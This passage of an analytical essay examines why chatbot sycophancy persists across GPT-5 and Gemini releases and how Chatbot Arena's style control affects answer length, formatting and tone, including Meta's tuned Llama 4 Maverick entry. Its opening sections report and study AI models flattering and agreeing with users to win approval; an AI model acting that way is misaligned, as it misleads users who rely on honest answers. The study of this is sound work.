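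A constant bias also explains the size and speed of the changes poorly. It can't account for a surge within one update, or for a rise and fall over three generations of Gemini, unless something else changed too. It also has trouble explaining the fall in GPT-5. In the two-type model, even a developer that discarded every variant with trait B could lower the trait's share by only 55%, from 0.78 to 0.35, but OpenAI reports reductions of 64% to 75%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's scores aren't shares of variants, but a bias as strong as trait B's looks unlikely unless the new training weakened the bias itself. Nobody has reported sycophancy returning in a model after its developer removed both the penalty and the rewards, which is the observation that would count as regeneration.

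Rewards and biases may together set a floor, so that developers can reduce sycophancy but not eliminate it. This mixed reading is probably the most natural explanation for GPT-5's two-thirds reduction and the flat trend across the market. Gemini 3.0's return to roughly the level of 2.0 could also fit this reading.

Evidence that a floor exists is much harder to find. If there were one, each further attempt to reduce sycophancy should achieve less than the last. Detecting this pattern would require scores from the same test across several models. OpenAI has published such scores for only one step, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The Gemini series has three data points, but nothing is known about how hard Google tried to reduce sycophancy at each.

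One result in the Gemini audit seems to contradict a floor on sycophancy. With no added instructions, the eight models averaged 2.21 on a scale that starts at 1. A short instruction to put truth above agreement lowered the average to 1.16. When users demanded praise, the same instruction lowered it from 3.27 to 1.28. If a few sentences can do this, developers could make chatbots much less sycophantic almost immediately, and the fact that they don't suggests they have reasons not to.

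However, the instruction suppresses the tendency only while it is in the prompt, and Keough tested it only on prompts designed to provoke sycophancy. He didn't test its effect on ordinary requests, such as help with a wedding speech. A chatbot that challenges everything would be tiresome, and users might leave. Users would then be setting a kind of floor on sycophancy, and the mixed reading would look a lot like the first.

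A developer could test why some sycophancy persists by training three copies of the same model. The first would keep the penalty for sycophancy. The second would drop the penalty but still learn from the approval of users and raters, and the third would learn from neither the penalty nor approval. If sycophancy rose only in the second copy, the reward for approval would be the likely cause. If it also rose in the third, the data and training method would be producing it again.

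## Leaderboard rules and the style of answers

Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the answer they prefer. Researchers at UC Berkeley, publishing under the name LMSYS, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which was then renamed Arena. Developers quote a model's rank when they announce it. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores. When Arena changes how it calculates the scores, it also changes which habits raise a model's score.

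Arena can't simply rank models by how many votes they win, because some face stronger opponents. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a strength and picks the strengths that best fit all the votes. If a and b are the strengths of models A and B,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Arena publishes the models' strengths on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. Two equally strong models each win half the time, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

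### Style control

This ranking rewards anything that wins votes, including length and formatting. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds four differences between the two answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + style))

style = 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold text

Each difference is A's count minus B's, divided by their sum and then rescaled so the weights are comparable. LMSYS estimated the weights and the strengths together from the votes.

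Suppose A writes longer and more heavily formatted answers than B, so that each of the four differences equals 1, and A wins 55% of their battles. In the ordinary formula, a − b must be 0.20, which puts A 35 points ahead. With style control, the four weights add up to 0.32. The total must still be 0.20, so a − b is 0.20 − 0.32 = −0.12, which puts B 21 points ahead. If both models wrote in the same style, A would win about 47% of the time.

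Length makes up more than three quarters of the style term in this example. When the formula leaves length out, the weight on lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

The weights come from differences between battles, so length gets a positive weight if models tend to win more often when they write more than their opponent. But a longer answer may also be a better one. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which could be both longer and more likely to be right. The weight for length would then include some of the value of the reasoning, and style control would remove credit that the model deserved. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

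AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a baseline model, has its own correction for length. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies the tanh function, which levels off at 1. These are the two measures for some invented pairs of answers, with a standard deviation of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for AlpacaEval:

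| Lengths in tokens | Arena's measure, before rescaling | AlpacaEval's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 20 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 520 and 500 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 900 and 300 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,500 and 300 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Arena's measure depends on the ratio of the two answers' lengths, so 20 extra tokens count for much more in a short answer than in a long one. AlpacaEval treats the first two pairs alike, and once an answer is several hundred tokens longer than the other answer, further length hardly counts.

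A bigger difference for developers is that Arena's voters are people, who still like long answers however their votes are adjusted. AlpacaEval corrects for the taste of an automatic judge, which users may not share.

### What happened to the ranks

Before style control, five models shared sixth place on the main leaderboard. Afterwards they ranged from fourth to eighteenth.

| Model | All prompts, before and after | Hard prompts, before and after |
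|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 → 9 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

LMSYS computed both rankings from the same votes on the same answers, so the new formula accounts for all of the movement. ChatGPT-4o-latest stayed first in both, so a model could write in a popular style and still rank highly without credit for that style.

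At first, style control was only an optional view. In a screenshot Willison posted on 17 April 2025, the ordinary rank still comes first and the style-controlled rank has its own column. On 26 August, Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to ordinary Bradley-Terry because style had a different effect there. This implies that style control was already the default elsewhere. The switch therefore came between those dates, probably before 14 July, because Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* begins then and has no entry for it.

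Rank changes around the switch are much harder to interpret than those of August 2024. Arena relaunched its site on 27 May 2025 and began letting people continue a conversation after voting, passing the winning answer on to the next two models. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that Gemini models did worse in these later votes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. A model could therefore have moved up or down that summer for reasons unrelated to style control.

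### Tone and emojis

In April 2025, Arena extended the method to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, ignoring what the user had written. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, and the top five models in Willison's screenshot spanned only 47 points.

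Those percentages don't account for differences between models. If the best models are also the most cheerful, some of the 64% reflects their quality. Arena's regression does account for these differences, and positive tone still had a strong effect. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

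Voters didn't always prefer cheerful answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot for insults and receive them. Like Arena's style analysis, this one is observational, so it can't fully separate the effect of a pleasant tone from that of a good answer.

Arena planned to add tone control to every category of the leaderboard. The changelog has no record of this change, so a cheerful tone may still raise a model's position in the default ranking.

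### Developers tune for the ranking

Style control can influence new models only if developers care about the ranking, as Meta clearly did. In April 2025, Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick in Arena from the one it released. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, optimised for human preference. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the released version to the leaderboard. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that tuning a version to rank near the top had been fairly easy, and that the released version had no such tuning and ranked lower.

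*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) compared the style of answers in Arena battles, controlling for topic and time of year. Of the nine Meta models in the study, the tuned Maverick wrote the longest answers, used tables most often, had the most positive tone and used the simplest words. The released Maverick was nearer the middle on tone. The two versions share a name, a maker and a release date, so this is about as close to a controlled comparison as commercial models offer. It suggests that tuning for voters quickly changes style. LMSYS had introduced style control as an optional view more than seven months earlier, so that view had not removed the incentive.

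Developers can also raise their rank by testing several unreleased versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by researchers at Cohere Labs, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere, criticised this practice later that month. It also found that makers of proprietary models tend to get higher top scores, and that these scores appear to rise with the number of models a company enters.

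LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the claim that private testing can add 100 points or more. LMArena said that number came from a simulation and depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes came in. It added that every developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January.

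Arena's estimate is plausible for luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical versions would come out roughly 14 points too high. But developers test versions that differ. If the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best will be about 31 points above their average, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. But if some versions win votes with longer or more cheerful answers, private testing also selects for those traits, whether or not the developer intends it.

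Arena has since tightened its rules. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they test is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ.

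### What style control should do to later models

Style control removes the advantage a model gained from the length of its answers, but it doesn't give short answers an advantage. Existing models change rank at once, but answers can change only in models that developers train or choose with the new ranking in mind.

The correction is exact only on average, because it uses the same weights for all kinds of question. Caoui finds that voters like formatting most when they want information or practical advice. Using more formatting than a rival should still help a little on those questions. The correction slightly penalizes extra formatting on questions where voters care less about it.

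Voters' tastes should stay the same, since voters see the answers and not the formula. LMArena's finding that the style weights were fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025 supports this, and those months cover most of the period when the default could have changed.

A company that stopped caring about Arena would still have a commercial reason to format its answers nicely, to please users with similar tastes. Caoui estimates that changes in features such as tone, readability and formatting account for 44% to 47% of the increase in what users got out of chatbots for practical advice between July 2024 and July 2025. The figure depends on whether people choose a chatbot for each question or stick with one company. Arena's voters are more technical than most users, so the share may be different for the public.

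Style control therefore removes only part of the reward for style, perhaps less than half. In the two-type model, removing part of the reward left most of trait A in place. So if the ranking matters, longer answers and heavier formatting should spread more slowly or decline a little, but not disappear. If other rewards, copying or a learning bias keep answers long, the new default should make hardly any difference.

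Developers might also turn to features that the original style control doesn't cover, such as tables and compliments, which can please voters as bold headings do. A fall in bold text alone would therefore be weak evidence that models had become plainer.

### Answers in 2024 and 2025

Arena has published the full text of many battles, from two periods. Caoui measured the answers in both:

| Feature of the answers | June–August 2024 | April–July 2025 |
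|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 563 | 995 |
| Headers per answer | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Bold passages per answer | 6.2 | 18.0 |
| Bullet points per answer | 5.0 | 14.5 |
| Answers with a table | 2% | 10% |
| Answers with emojis | 2% | 15% |
| Answers with a positive tone | 12% | 18% |

Every feature in the table became more common, including the ones that style control covers. Formatting also grew faster than length, with bold passages rising from about 11 per 1,000 tokens in the first period to 18 in the second.

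The first period ended about when LMSYS introduced style control, and most of the models in the second period were trained while it was still optional. The figures therefore show that optional style control didn't stop the trend, but not what happened once it became the default, because developers had little or no time to respond before July 2025.

Some of the growth could come from a change in the mix of questions. Between the two periods, maths fell from 11% to 4% of English battles, while practical advice rose from 10% to 19%. But newer models still tended to write longer answers after Caoui controlled for topic.

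The trends differ between developers. Models from xAI and Google wrote the longest answers, followed by OpenAI's, while Anthropic's were consistently shorter. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in 30% to 40% of their answers, and Anthropic's models rarely used any. Tone became more positive in newer models from OpenAI, Google and Meta but barely changed in Anthropic's. The vocabulary in answers from OpenAI's models became easier to read, while the vocabulary in answers from Anthropic's became harder.

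All these companies faced the same ranking, so it can't explain the differences unless some cared about it more than others. Anthropic may have cared less, which would fit with Claude models rising when Arena controlled for style in 2024 and for tone in 2025. But Anthropic may also have given its raters different instructions or preferred a plainer style.

Style can also change without a new ranking rule. OpenAI listed "Fewer emojis" among the improvements in its March 2025 update to GPT-4o, before Arena published its analysis of emojis. The updated model moved to second place in both the ordinary and style-controlled rankings. Someone who knew only that emoji use had declined between early and late 2025 might have attributed the decline to Arena.

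### How to isolate the effect of the rule

I found no study that isolates the effect of style control on later models, and no counts like Caoui's for models released in 2026. A good test would use the same prompts to compare models that developers began training after the summer of 2025 with earlier ones.

The same formula ranks every developer, so hardly any are unaffected by the rule and could serve as a comparison group in an ordinary difference-in-differences study. Researchers could instead compare features within each model. If the ranking matters, length, headers, lists and bold text should have grown more slowly since the switch than tables, which Arena doesn't control for. Researchers could also add emojis and tone to the comparison if Arena confirms that its default ranking still ignores them. The comparison would exaggerate the effect if developers replaced bold headings with tables,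 and understate it if they made answers plainer by cutting tables along with the controlled features.

The search leaderboard offers a second comparison. From 26 August 2025, it again rewarded style, at least for a time, while the main text leaderboard did not. A company's search model might therefore have kept longer answers than its ordinary chatbot. But the two models often share weights, so training for one ranking could change the style of both. Search answers also have to show sources, which affects their format under either ranking.

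Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a serious confound because they spread during the same period. They may format their answers differently for reasons that have nothing to do with Arena, as the tables in o3 and o4-mini suggest. In this invented example, the new rule makes every kind of answer 10% shorter:

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
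| Ordinary models, average length | 900 tokens | 810 tokens |
| Reasoning models, average length | 1,200 tokens | 1,080 tokens |
| Share of answers from reasoning models | 20% | 80% |
| Average across all answers | 960 tokens | 1,026 tokens |

The overall average rises by 66 tokens even though the rule worked. Researchers should therefore compare each model only with earlier models of the same type, reasoning or non-reasoning. They should also count only the tokens in the visible answer, not the reasoning before it. Several developers offer the same model with and without reasoning, and comparing the two versions would show how much reasoning itself affects style.

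Other leaderboards also corrected for style. AlpacaEval did so before Arena, and the leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) controls for length, formatting and loading time. If answers did become plainer in 2026, it would be hard to tell how much of the change Arena caused.

Researchers need to measure style in the text itself, because how far each new model falls when Arena controls for style would not reveal a change across the whole market. The formula uses only relative differences between two answers, so if every developer halved the length of its answers, the differences and the ranks would stay the same.

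A laboratory experiment could avoid most of these problems. Arena has published about 240,000 battles from the two periods. Researchers could use them to train two reward models, one on the unadjusted votes and one with the effect of style removed. They could then train a copy of the same small model with each reward model. If only the first copy's answers got longer, the reward for style would be the likely cause. If both copies' answers got longer by the same amount, correcting the ranking would do little to shorten answers.
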